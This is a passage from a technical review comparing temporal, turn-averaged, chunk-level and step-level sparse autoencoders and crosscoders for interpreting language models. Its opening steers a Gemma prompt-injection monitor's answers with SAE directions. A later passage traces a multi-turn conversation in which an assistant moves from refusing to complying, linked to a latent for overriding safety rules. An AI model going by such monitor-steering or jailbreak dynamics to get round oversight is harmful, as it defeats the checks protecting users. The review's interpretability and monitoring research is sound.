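The researchers then tested whether the directions the probe relied on affect the monitor's answers. They cut each transcript off at various distances after the untrusted text and asked Gemma whether to flag it for prompt injection. For each SAE, they took the 128 latents with the largest probe weights and combined their directions into one vector. They scaled this vector to 10% of the length of the activation at the question's last token, then added it to that activation or subtracted it. Vectors from slow latents shifted the answer towards "yes" most strongly at every distance. Those from BatchTopK, Matryoshka and temporal SAEs had effects near zero or in the wrong direction.

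This is good evidence that the slow latents' directions matter to Gemma's answer. It doesn't show that persistence is the reason, because the edit happens at a single token and doesn't involve the states. Selecting latents with a probe may also disadvantage the other SAEs. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), latents that fire on a concept are often ineffective at producing it, and choosing latents by their effect on the output works much better.

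The monitor's answers were also close to guessing before the edits. An earlier version of the paper reports that Gemma's preference for "yes" over "no" had an AUC of 0.51 for detecting injections. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the edits changed only the monitor's answer. The agent that read the injected text was a different model, and they did not test whether slow latents affect what an agent does.

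### One fixed coefficient per latent

After training, a latent's coefficient is the same in every text. The state of a latent for French therefore decays at the same rate in the middle of a French novel as at the point where a bilingual document switches to English. Luo and colleagues list this lack of context-dependent resets as a limitation. Another is that each latent carries forward only its own values, so recent activity in a latent for colleges can't raise the state of one for exams.

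*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), which studies topic monitoring with SAE latents, discusses detectors that maintain a running state, with learned gates that set how much of the old state to keep at each token. Such a detector could hold a topic through a long passage and drop it when the subject changes. But its state has a fixed size, so a topic from many tokens ago lasts only as long as the gates retain it. The detector also does not change the SAE's dictionary, whereas a Persistent SAE learns its latents and their timescales together.

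## One code for many tokens: turn averages, chunks and temporal crosscoders

Temporal Feature Analysis, T-SAEs and Persistent SAEs all produce a code at every token, even for concepts that hold for hundreds of tokens. Another approach is to use one code for a whole stretch of text. A concept that lasts throughout the stretch then needs only one slot, but the code may no longer show where in the stretch the concept matters.

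### Averaging over a turn

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson use the simplest version in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. A turn is one message in a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. They average the activations at all the tokens in a turn $T$,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. The average has the same size as a single activation, so nothing else about the SAE has to change.

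The experiments used the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and a budget of 128 active latents per code. The training data contained about 266 million tokens in 1.58 million assistant turns, an average of 168 tokens per turn. An SAE that encodes every token therefore uses about 21,500 latent activations on an average turn, while a turn-averaged SAE uses 128.

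Averaging over a turn preserves the components its tokens share and shrinks those that differ. Suppose all 100 tokens in a turn share a biology component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 4, at right angles to all the others. In the average, the biology component still has length 3. Each token's own component shrinks to 0.04, and the combined length of all 100 is only 0.4. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes the fast changes from a signal and keeps the slow ones.

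Averaging filters features by how common they are, regardless of what they mean. If 30 of a turn's 100 tokens are nouns, and each has a component of length 4 along a shared noun direction, the average has a component of 1.2 along that direction. A single "not" may reverse the point of the whole message, but a component of length 4 on that one token shrinks to 0.04 in the average. If the first half of a turn is about biology and the second half is about law, the average looks like that of a turn mildly about both throughout.

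### Keeping the detail as well

Der and colleagues also tried two ways to keep the token-level information. The decoupled version splits each activation into the turn's average and the remainder, $x_t - \bar{x}$, and trains a separate SAE on each. The nested version is a single SAE with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_{h}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\bar{x}}_{h}$ is a reconstruction of the average from the first $h$ latents alone. In the main version, $\alpha$ is 1 and $h$ is half the dictionary. This resembles a T-SAE, which also reserves a group of latents for lasting information. However, the reserved latents have to reconstruct the turn's average, and the loss doesn't reward them for agreeing at neighbouring tokens.

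The table gives the normalized error on held-out turns:

| | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged SAE | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token SAE | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested SAE | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The error here is relative to the squared length of the activation, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE's error on single tokens is far above 1, so it can't serve as a coarser substitute for an ordinary SAE on individual tokens. The ordinary SAE also reconstructs averages poorly, though less so, as they look unlike any activation it was trained on.

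Averaging activations shrinks whatever varies between them and keeps any component they all share, which can lower the error by itself. In the earlier example, a shared component accounts for 80 of an activation's 100 units of squared length. If averaging reduces the other 20 to 5, guessing only the shared component gives an error of 0.20 on single tokens and 5/85, or about 0.06, on averages. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline, so the difference between 0.097 and 0.162 doesn't show that averages are easier to explain.

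The nested SAE is only slightly worse on single tokens (0.167 against 0.162), so it is the most practical of these designs for anyone who needs both levels. The decoupled version looks worse partly because of how the comparison counts latents. It uses 64 for the average and 64 for the remainder, to match the usual 128 per token. But the 64 for the average are the same at every token in the turn, so they need to be counted only once. A 168-token turn therefore uses about 10,800 latent activations in total, half as many as with the per-token SAE. If the decoupled version matched the per-token SAE's total, the remainder could have 127 latents per token.

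A more basic drawback is that researchers can't use this method to trace how turn-level latents influence token-level ones. If they remove a turn-level latent from the model's activations, every token in the turn shifts by the same amount, so $x_t - \bar{x}$ doesn't change and neither does the second SAE's output. Both SAEs' inputs also depend on the whole turn, including tokens after $t$, so neither is available until the turn has ended.

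### How well the latents describe a turn

To compare the latents themselves, Der and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude describe each one from the 25 examples that activated it most. For each of 2,000 held-out turns, they listed the descriptions of the 128 most active latents. Per-token and nested SAEs produce a value at each token, so they ranked those SAEs' latents by either the sum or the maximum over the turn.

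In one test, a judge model saw a list of descriptions and had to pick the matching text out of ten. In two others, the judge compared lists by how completely they covered a 24-part summary of the turn, which included topic, tone, structure and intent. The last test replaced the judge with a model that turns text into vectors, which was used to measure how similar the descriptions were to the parts of the summary.

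| | Correct text picked from ten | Pairwise wins for completeness | Average rank out of five | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

As the averaging argument predicts, the per-token SAE is best at identifying a text and the turn-averaged SAE is best at describing one. The per-token SAE identifies texts well because rare words distinguish one text from another. The turn-averaged SAE gives the most complete descriptions on three different measures.

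The size of the advantage is much less certain. An average rank of 2.03 corresponds to winning about 74% of pairings, well below the 87.9% in the direct comparison. The result also depends on the judge model and how it is prompted. When the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, a common way to fix its format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged list only 49% of the time. A smaller Claude model preferred it 83% of the time when given the start of the answer and 63% when not.

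The descriptions may favour the turn-averaged SAE too. Claude saw whole turns when it described turn-averaged latents, but when it described per-token latents, individual tokens in the turns were marked. Marking tokens will tend to produce descriptions of those tokens. Redescribing the per-token latents from whole turns, with one summed value per turn, would show how much of the gap comes from the latents and how much from the prompt.

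In one hand-picked example, the turn is a single sentence that wrongly gives 95 as the largest number under 100 without a 9 in it. The active turn-averaged latents included one described as "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the descriptions of the active per-token latents mentioned only digits and arithmetic. Averaging may have revealed that the model represents its answer as wrong. But if chatbots in the data usually got such puzzles wrong, a latent for the type of puzzle would get the same description. Running the sentence again with the correct answer, 88, would distinguish these two explanations.

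Turn averages also make it easier to trace what influenced a model's output in a long conversation. An attribution graph estimates how much each active latent affects latents in later layers and the output. For ten turns with 250 tokens in total, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 nodes with turn-averaged latents and 128,000 with per-token ones. In one 14-turn conversation, the assistant went from refusing to complying to repeating itself senselessly. The turn-averaged graph linked the repetition to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and then to nuclear weapons in earlier turns, whereas the per-token graph led to "JSON" and the names of chemical compounds.

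Der and colleagues attribute the difference to the per-token SAE having no latent for such attempts. That can't be a general limitation of per-token SAEs, because the one they trained at a different layer has several latents for jailbreaks. In a more systematic check, using 36,000 small edits to the model's activations, the predicted effects matched the actual effects less closely for turn-averaged latents than for the other two kinds. The turn-averaged graphs also left the most of the model's computation unexplained, and the nested ones left the least.

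### Scattered firing

Der and colleagues chose to average across tokens partly because concept latents in per-token SAEs fire on scattered tokens. Bhalla and colleagues designed the T-SAE expecting nearly the opposite, that meaning changes smoothly from one token to the next. Rewarding smoothness would repair the scatter if the SAE causes it, but would distort the code if the scatter reflects how the model works.

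There are good reasons to think some of it is real. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the activation at a period contains summary information about the preceding sentence. Mor Geva and colleagues found that models collect information about a person or place at the last token of its name. A latent that fires mainly at such tokens may accurately reflect where the model stores the information. This would also fit with the fact that slow latents in Persistent SAEs tend to fire on punctuation.

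An SAE can also produce scatter where the model has none, through thresholds, absorption and competition for the budget. The measurements by Luo and colleagues suggest that this happens. In their fitted curve for natural documents, the extra signal along a latent's direction 16 tokens after it fires is still about 41% of its value one token after. If concepts were present only at isolated points, the signal should drop much closer to zero between them. (Their average includes tokens where the latent fires again, though, so it overstates what is there when the latent is silent.)

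Most likely, a concept's strength does vary from token to token, and the SAE exaggerates the variation by turning weak values into zeros. If so, both groups are partly right. Turn-averaged SAEs can't show how much each is right, because in a 100-token turn, a strength of 1 at every token gives the same average as a strength of 10 at ten tokens and zero at the rest.

Turn-averaged latents could, however, help test whether the gaps in per-token latents are real. One could measure each token's activation along the direction of a turn-averaged latent for some topic, using only texts about that topic. A roughly level signal would mean that the gaps are artefacts, and isolated peaks would mean that they are real. To find out whether the model uses the concept where the per-token latent is inactive, one could remove the direction only at those tokens and check whether the model's later output changes.

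### Predicting the next chunk

Conversations come divided into turns, but books and web pages don't. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues use chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from the Pile instead. They take two adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the same document and run the language model on each separately, so that attention can't carry anything from one to the other. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations, and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ is the SAE's output for input $\mu$, two of their three designs minimise

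$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|\mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A)\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A)\|_2^2 + \|\mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_B)\|_2^2\Big)$$

apart from a scaling constant and the usual term that revives inactive latents. Mean-Chunk is the same idea as a turn-averaged SAE. Cross-Chunk encodes one chunk and has to predict the other.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both about biology, but $A$ describes chloroplasts and $B$ describes mice. A "chloroplast" latent helps Mean-Chunk reconstruct $A$. It does little for Cross-Chunk, because text about chloroplasts rarely predicts text about mice, so the budget goes to "biology" instead. A constant code would not help Cross-Chunk either, so no comparison with unrelated texts is needed to rule one out. However, neighbouring chunks also share properties other than their subject, such as indentation in a computer program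 or tense in a novel.

Joint-Chunk combines the two objectives. All its latents reconstruct $A$, and the first half of them also predict $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\mu_A - \hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A)\|_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\mu_B - \hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A)\|_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

The numbers $b_{\text{self}}$ and $b_{\text{partner}}$ are the errors from always guessing the average target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the first task has 80% of the weight.

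For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a dense network to predict one chunk's average from the other's. It explained 68% of the variance, and Joint-Chunk's sparse code explained 67%. These results indicate strong persistence, since the two chunks have no tokens in common and the model processed them separately. As with the measurements by Luo and colleagues, however, much of this persistence may reflect the type of document rather than the topic. Both figures are higher than the 40% that Lubana and colleagues got for single activations on web text, as expected if averaging removes most of what is hard to predict.

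### What the chunk-level latents captured

The researchers trained all three designs, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE, on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a middle-to-late layer. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and a budget of 128, and was trained on the same billion tokens of text. The researchers then drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and, for each latent, showed a judge model ten passages that strongly activated it. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a concept that no simple rule about words or formatting could explain.

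By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. The T-SAE's share was 16.8%, so rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens didn't increase it. The reward applies to only a fifth of a T-SAE's latents, but a large improvement in those should still have been visible. Averaging seems to change what most latents represent in a way that the T-SAE's loss doesn't, though about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents failed the test.

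Cross-Chunk did best on the earlier test of finding passages from the same document that share few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates of the same length 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the T-SAE. Some advantage was to be expected, since training Cross-Chunk amounts to predicting a partner from the same document.

A test on scientific papers is more informative because its labels were not used in training. Wang and colleagues assigned each recent paper to one of eight fields according to the ten earlier papers with the most similar codes. Cross-Chunk got 77.4% right, BatchTopK 74.5%, the T-SAE 74.4% and Mean-Chunk 73.6%. Averaging alone therefore did not improve accuracy, and the gain came from training Cross-Chunk to predict a neighbouring passage.

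These comparisons also depend on how the token-level SAE's codes are combined into one code per passage. The researchers encoded each token, applied the threshold and then averaged the codes. For chunk-level SAEs, they averaged the activations first and encoded the result. The averaged token codes include every latent that fired anywhere in the passage, and latents for common words and punctuation fire in almost all passages, which probably makes unrelated passages look more alike. Search engines give less weight to common words to handle a similar problem, and giving less weight to common latents might improve the token-level results considerably.

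### Backtracking without the word "wait"

The largest gap was in detecting backtracking without cue words. Mean-Chunk found 66% of these cases, while the two token-level SAEs each found less than 5%. Interpreting these numbers depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues built the test.

A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and causal explanation. For each SAE, the researchers used 400 of the passages to choose the latent that best detected each kind. They set each latent's cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary Pile documents. A rate below 5% on the cue-free passages is therefore no better than the background rate, which means the chosen latents had in effect stopped detecting the reasoning.

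For each of the other 100 passages, the model then wrote two new ones. One kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and the other kept the words but removed the reasoning. The cue words included those on which the two token-level SAEs' latents had fired. Nothing similar was done for the chunk-level latents, so the test removed what the token-level latents relied on but not what the chunk-level ones did. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that someone searching for reasoning will often face passages without such words. That describes the practical problem fairly, but the unequal treatment makes the test a poor measure of which SAE is better overall. On the original passages, the T-SAE had the highest detection rate.

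Scoring also differed between the two kinds of SAE. A token-level latent's score was its highest value at any token in the document, and a chunk-level latent's score was its highest value for any chunk. When the researchers rescored the token-level SAEs by first averaging their codes within 128-token chunks, BatchTopK's rate of detecting backtracking in the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rate of correctly rejecting passages that had only the words rose by 24 points. The T-SAE's results changed by no more than five points, so pooling can't explain its failure on the cue-free passages.

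However, the rescoring kept the latents chosen under the original method. A latent that fires once, very strongly, on "wait" is a better choice when scoring by the maximum over tokens than by the average. Choosing again under the new scoring might have found a latent that responds more weakly but throughout the passage. Using several latents at once could also help, because a token-level SAE may spread backtracking over many of them.

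### Reasoning steps

Fixed-length chunks ignore where the text's own units begin and end. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use one step of a written solution as the unit, splitting the text at punctuation or line breaks. Their encoder, a small language model, reads the problem and all the steps so far, and its final activation is converted into a sparse code for the latest step. The decoder, a second language model, has to reproduce the latest step word for word from the earlier steps and the code.

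The loss is the error in predicting the step's words plus an L1 penalty on the code. Because the decoder already has the earlier steps, the code only needs to contain what the latest step adds. If a step reuses a number from the line before, the code can indicate which number to copy without storing the number. This is close to what nostalgebraist asked for in 2024, a code that is never penalized twice for the same information.

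Yang and colleagues tested this by encoding a step in one solution and decoding it in another. Judge models rated how free the result was of the original solution's background on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were all above 4.9. This is good evidence that the code leaves out old information, but not that it carries the new information across, since a decoder that didn't use the code and just continued the second solution would also score 5.

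They also trained small networks to predict properties of each step from its code, and compared the results with codes from a token-level SAE, which a further network combined across the step:

| | Most common answer or average | Token-level SAE, combined | Step-level, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Step-level, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, grade-school problems | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
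| Correctness, competition problems | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Follows logically, competition problems | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in step length, grade-school problems | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The huge improvement in predicting length is almost guaranteed, because the decoder can't reproduce a step unless the code indicates where the step ends. The loss doesn't require the code to contain information about correctness. The advantage in predicting correctness is modest on easy problems, and the token-level SAE is slightly better on hard ones.

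The encoder receives the finished step before producing the code, so the experiment doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The encoder also started out as Qwen or Llama but was then trained for the task, so its latents describe a new network, whereas an ordinary SAE decomposes the activations of an unmodified language model. The codes aren't very sparse either. They have only as many entries as the encoder's activation, and on average 29% of them are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with about 0.1% in the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a budget of 20.

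### Crosscoders

Averages discard the order of the tokens, but a single code for several tokens can preserve it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic developed crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder shares one code among several activations but reconstructs each one separately. They were interested in layers rather than tokens. A concept that appears in layer 5 of a model often stays in the activations for many more layers, so training a separate SAE on each layer produces many copies of the same latent.

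If $x^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, a crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent can have a different direction in each layer but only one value across all layers. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the separate SAEs duplicate each other. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

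*Crosscoding Through Time* (ICML, 2026) applies the idea to positions in a text. In the most direct version, $l$ would stand for the position within a short window of tokens, with all activations taken from the same layer. For a window of five tokens in a biology text, one latent could then supply the biology direction at all five. Another could represent a sequence, such as a claim at the first two tokens and a retraction at the last three. An average can't represent that order, except to the extent that the model has already recorded it in its activations.

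Whether sharing a latent across tokens reduces the sparsity penalty depends on how sparsity is enforced. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its directions. If the biology latent has a value of 3 and its directions have length 1, the penalty for five tokens is $3 \times 5 = 15$, the same as for an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty whose latent fires five times at that value. A temporal crosscoder with this penalty would therefore need only one latent for a lasting concept, but the penalty would still grow with each token. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a version that uses the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, which gives $3 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 6.7$. Under a TopK rule, the latent would take one slot instead of five.

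Brief concepts create the opposite problem. A noun at the first token of the window and a noun at the third need different latents, because the noun direction has to appear at a different position. A window of five tokens could therefore require up to five copies of every latent for a word, suffix or punctuation mark. This follows from the equations, which don't establish how often it happens in trained temporal crosscoders. Sending lasting concepts through a crosscoder and brief ones through an ordinary SAE would avoid the duplication.

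*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of two artificial and four real-world tasks for testing how well a method captures structure over time. According to its abstract, temporal crosscoders did best on both artificial tasks and two of the real-world ones. They detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at causing it. It's unclear from the abstract whether the 40% is relative. If it is, the rate could have risen from 50% to 70%, or from 5% to 7%. The same researchers designed the method and the benchmark, but another method did better on each of the other two real-world tasks, which suggests that the benchmark wasn't simply built around temporal crosscoders.

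## How the alternatives compare, and whether they reduce the faults

Researchers have barely tested whether any of these methods reduces feature splitting, absorption or duplication. They have mostly measured other things, such as how smoothly a code changes or how well it identifies the subject of a text. The designs also differ so much that few of their scores are directly comparable:

| Method | Assumption about time | What is sparse | What is dense | Added parameters | Unit of text | Models tested |
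|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Earlier tokens predict part of each activation, and the rest is independent | Novel code | Predictable code | About 1 billion with 16,384 latents | Token, plus all earlier tokens | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-160M |
| T-SAE | High-level concepts stay the same at neighbouring tokens | Whole code | – | None | Token (pairs in training) | Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (partly trained) |
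| Persistent SAE | Each latent fades at its own fixed rate | Code | State | One per latent | Token, plus a running state | Ten Pythia, Gemma and Llama models |
| Turn-averaged SAE | One code can describe a whole turn | Code | – | None | Turn in a conversation | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Chunk-level SAEs | One code can describe a chunk, or predict the next one | Code | – | None, or one offset vector | 32–512 tokens | Qwen3.5-9B |
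| Step-level SAE | Only what a step adds needs encoding | Code (16–29% active) | – | Two language models | Reasoning step | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B |
| Temporal crosscoder | One latent can have a different direction at each position | Code | – | An encoder and decoder per position, in the direct version | Window of tokens | Language models, on TempBench |

### Absorption and splitting scores

Bhalla and colleagues seem to have run the only direct test. They used SAEBench's absorption test, which is based on the first letters of words, to compare a T-SAE with a Matryoshka SAE:

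| | Absorption fraction | Full absorption | Split latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.28 ± 0.16 | 2.19 ± 1.74 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.22 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.17 | 1.96 ± 1.18 |

Lower is better in every column, so the T-SAE did slightly worse on all three. Bhalla and colleagues write that it has fewer split latents, but their table shows that it has more.

This contradiction hardly matters, because the differences are tiny compared with the spreads. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 26 letters, the standard error is about 0.045 for each difference in absorption and 0.41 for the difference in splitting. All three differences are then well below one standard error. (Comparing the two SAEs letter by letter would be more sensitive, since some letters are probably hard for both.)

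The test was meant to check whether the temporal loss makes absorption worse. The results show no clear sign that it does, and no sign that it reduces absorption. The baseline already has the nested loss, which reduces absorption, and there is no result for a BatchTopK SAE, which has neither loss.

First-letter absorption is also a poor test of a temporal loss. A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption mainly among its inner latents, and the temporal loss tends to push spelling latents out of that group because spelling changes with every word. First-letter absorption could therefore get slightly worse even if topic absorption improved.

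A splitting test for topics would need little new data, because Bhalla and colleagues already have subject labels and sparse probes for their exam questions. They could count a split whenever one more latent raises the F1 score for a subject by more than 0.03, the usual rule for letters. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains SAEs to learn hierarchies of latents, also requires an F1 of at least 0.4 before it treats a latent as representing a letter. The same cutoff would be sensible for subjects. T-SAEs identify subjects better than ordinary SAEs when the probe can use only a few latents. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that T-SAEs split subjects less, because a T-SAE could score higher with every number of latents and still spread each subject over just as many.

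Lubana and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues report no absorption or splitting scores for their methods, and there seem to be none for turn-averaged SAEs or temporal crosscoders. Lubana and colleagues argue that a sparsity budget too small for the activations' geometry can cause feature splitting. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they compare the shapes that codes trace over a text and don't count split latents.

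Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that learning a timescale for each latent doesn't gather a topic into a single latent. In a Persistent SAE, they found groups of latents that fire near each other, including groups for sports, clinical studies and family. They don't show the same groups for an ordinary SAE, so we don't know whether a Persistent SAE spreads topics less.

### Duplication

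The usual check for duplicates compares each latent with its most similar neighbour. *Tree SAE* averages these similarities over the dictionary and interprets a high average as a sign that several latents represent the same information. None of the papers that introduce T-SAEs, Persistent SAEs or chunk-level SAEs reports this score, but it needs no labels and could be computed for the trained T-SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues have released.

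Wang and colleagues do report a score that might seem relevant, which they call dictionary utilization. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activation and $N$ is the number of latents that fire at all, utilization is

$$\frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

This equals 1 when every latent has the same share. Cross-Chunk, which predicts a neighbouring passage, scores 32.5%, more than five times the BatchTopK SAE's score.

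But evenly used latents can still be duplicates. Suppose four latents have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for a utilization of 64%. Replacing the first with two identical latents at 35% each would raise utilization to 83%.

### Two sets of results for the same method

Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs as a baseline, on the same layers of the same two models as Bhalla and colleagues. Some of their results differ sharply from the originals:

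| | Bhalla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, smoothness of high-level / low-level latents | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, smoothness of high-level / low-level latents | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Pythia-160M, latents that ever fire, T-SAE / BatchTopK | 87% / 84% | 79% / 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, latents that ever fire, T-SAE / BatchTopK | 78% / 66% | 75% / 92% |

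In the replication on Pythia-160M, the latents that the loss is supposed to make smooth have higher smoothness scores than the other group, which means they are less smooth. Luo and colleagues don't comment on this.

Someone may have swapped the two Pythia columns. As published, the replication's overall score of 0.13 implies that only about 30% of the latents active in a text are high-level. Swapping the columns raises this to about 70%, closer to the roughly 60% that the original scores imply. This evidence is weak because the published scores are rounded, but a swap is a simpler explanation than the difference in losses. Bhalla and colleagues weight the two reconstruction terms equally, while Luo and colleagues give the high-level term a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The lower weight should make the high-level latents smoother, because the loss puts less pressure on them to reconstruct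 fast-changing information.

Luo and colleagues also report that the T-SAE's two groups aren't clearly separated by how long the signal lasts along their directions, so a swap might not be the full explanation. Retraining the Pythia T-SAE with the original weights would be an easy way to check.

The difference between the two papers in how many latents ever fire seems to come mainly from the baseline. For Gemma-2-2B, the T-SAE's share is similar in both, but the BatchTopK SAE's is 66% in the original and 92% in the replication. The original results suggest that the temporal loss keeps more of the dictionary in use, while the replication suggests the opposite.

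Wang and colleagues trained a third version, which divides the similarities in the contrastive loss by a temperature of 0.1. In the earlier example of a biology article, a contract and a recipe, this would reduce the biology token's term from 0.67 to about 0.001. Such a loss has almost no further effect once a passage is easy to tell from the others in its batch. Their finding that a T-SAE has no more high-level latents than an ordinary SAE may therefore not apply to the original version.

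### Reconstruction and size

Luo and colleagues also trained Temporal Feature Analysis. Their results for Gemma-2-2B are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the three methods that produce a code at every token:

| | Variance explained | Using only the largest 20 entries | Entries the decoder reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.729 | 0.717 | 20 | 75.5 million |
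| T-SAE | 0.702 | 0.681 | 20 | 75.5 million |
| Persistent SAE | 0.725 | 0.689 | 560 | 75.5 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.623 | 0.294 | 3,678 | 1,112 million |

Temporal Feature Analysis does worst here, even though it is about 15 times as large as the others. On Pythia-160M it comes much closer to the others, explaining 0.913 of the variance compared with 0.931 for BatchTopK and 0.933 for the Persistent SAE. But Lubana and colleagues found that it matched a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

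The training setups could explain this. Luo and colleagues limited the novel code to 20 active latents per token, whereas the original seems to use well over 100. They trained on half as many tokens and used the same learning rate for every method, which may not suit a much larger one. They also used TopK for the novel code. In the original work, TopK often made training fail on Llama, though rarely on Gemma. So the comparison shows that Temporal Feature Analysis does badly under conditions that suit small SAEs, but it may do better under others.

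The parameter count isn't fixed either. The added billion matches an attention layer with four square matrices, each as wide as the dictionary:

$$4 \times 16{,}384^2 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

Doubling the dictionary would therefore quadruple the attention layer's parameter count. But Lubana and colleagues report that reconstruction stays about the same when they make the layer's internal vectors much shorter. If those vectors had length 64, the four matrices would have only about 4 million parameters. That is still far more than the 16,384 that a Persistent SAE adds, but small compared with the dictionary.

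Temporal Feature Analysis is at a disadvantage in the column for the largest 20 entries because its predictable code is low-rank instead of sparse. But its low score there reflects a problem for anyone who wants to read the code one latent at a time.

### Scores that mean different things

Even variance explained isn't comparable when the methods reconstruct different things. Cross-Chunk has to predict a passage it never receives, so Wang and colleagues divide its score by that of a dense network with the same task. This is reasonable, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. As they gave more weight to predicting the neighbour in Joint-Chunk, which does both tasks, its performance fell on each:

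| Weight on the neighbour | Variance explained, own chunk | Variance explained, neighbour | Combined relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.926 | 0.670 | 0.936 |
| 1.5 | 0.897 | 0.662 | 0.938 |

The combined score rises anyway, because the extra weight goes to the task where Joint-Chunk is closer to its reference.

Smoothness has a different problem. The T-SAE's loss and the Persistent SAE's running average produce it by design, and a turn-averaged SAE's code can't change within a turn.

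The size of the effect also depends on the measure. For Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues compared the T-SAE's high-level latents with the first 20% of a Matryoshka SAE's latents. One measure uses a Fourier transform to calculate the ratio of the fast part of each latent's signal to the slow part, and the two groups scored almost the same (0.75 and 0.77). Another repeatedly averages the signal over neighbouring tokens and tracks what is lost, and the T-SAE scored about half as much (3.85 and 7.94).

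The main smoothness score can even improve when a latent is duplicated. It averages each active latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens. Replacing a latent that jumps from 0 to 4 with two identical latents that each jump from 0 to 2 halves the score without changing the reconstruction.

Averaging also affects comparisons of similarity. In Luo and colleagues' test on one text with four subjects, similarity within subjects exceeded similarity between subjects by 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level code, 0.03 for the Persistent SAE's slow latents' code, and 0.57 for the slow latents' states. So the T-SAE's code separates the subjects better than the Persistent SAE's code does, and the Persistent SAE separates them better only after averaging. Applying the same running average to the T-SAE's code would make the comparison fairer.

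### Interpretability scores

Automated interpretability usually favours latents for particular tokens, but Wang and colleagues changed the test so that the judge predicts only whether a latent is active somewhere in a passage of 128 tokens. If an explanation matches a share $r^+$ of the active passages and correctly rejects a share $r^-$ of the inactive ones, its score is

$$\frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

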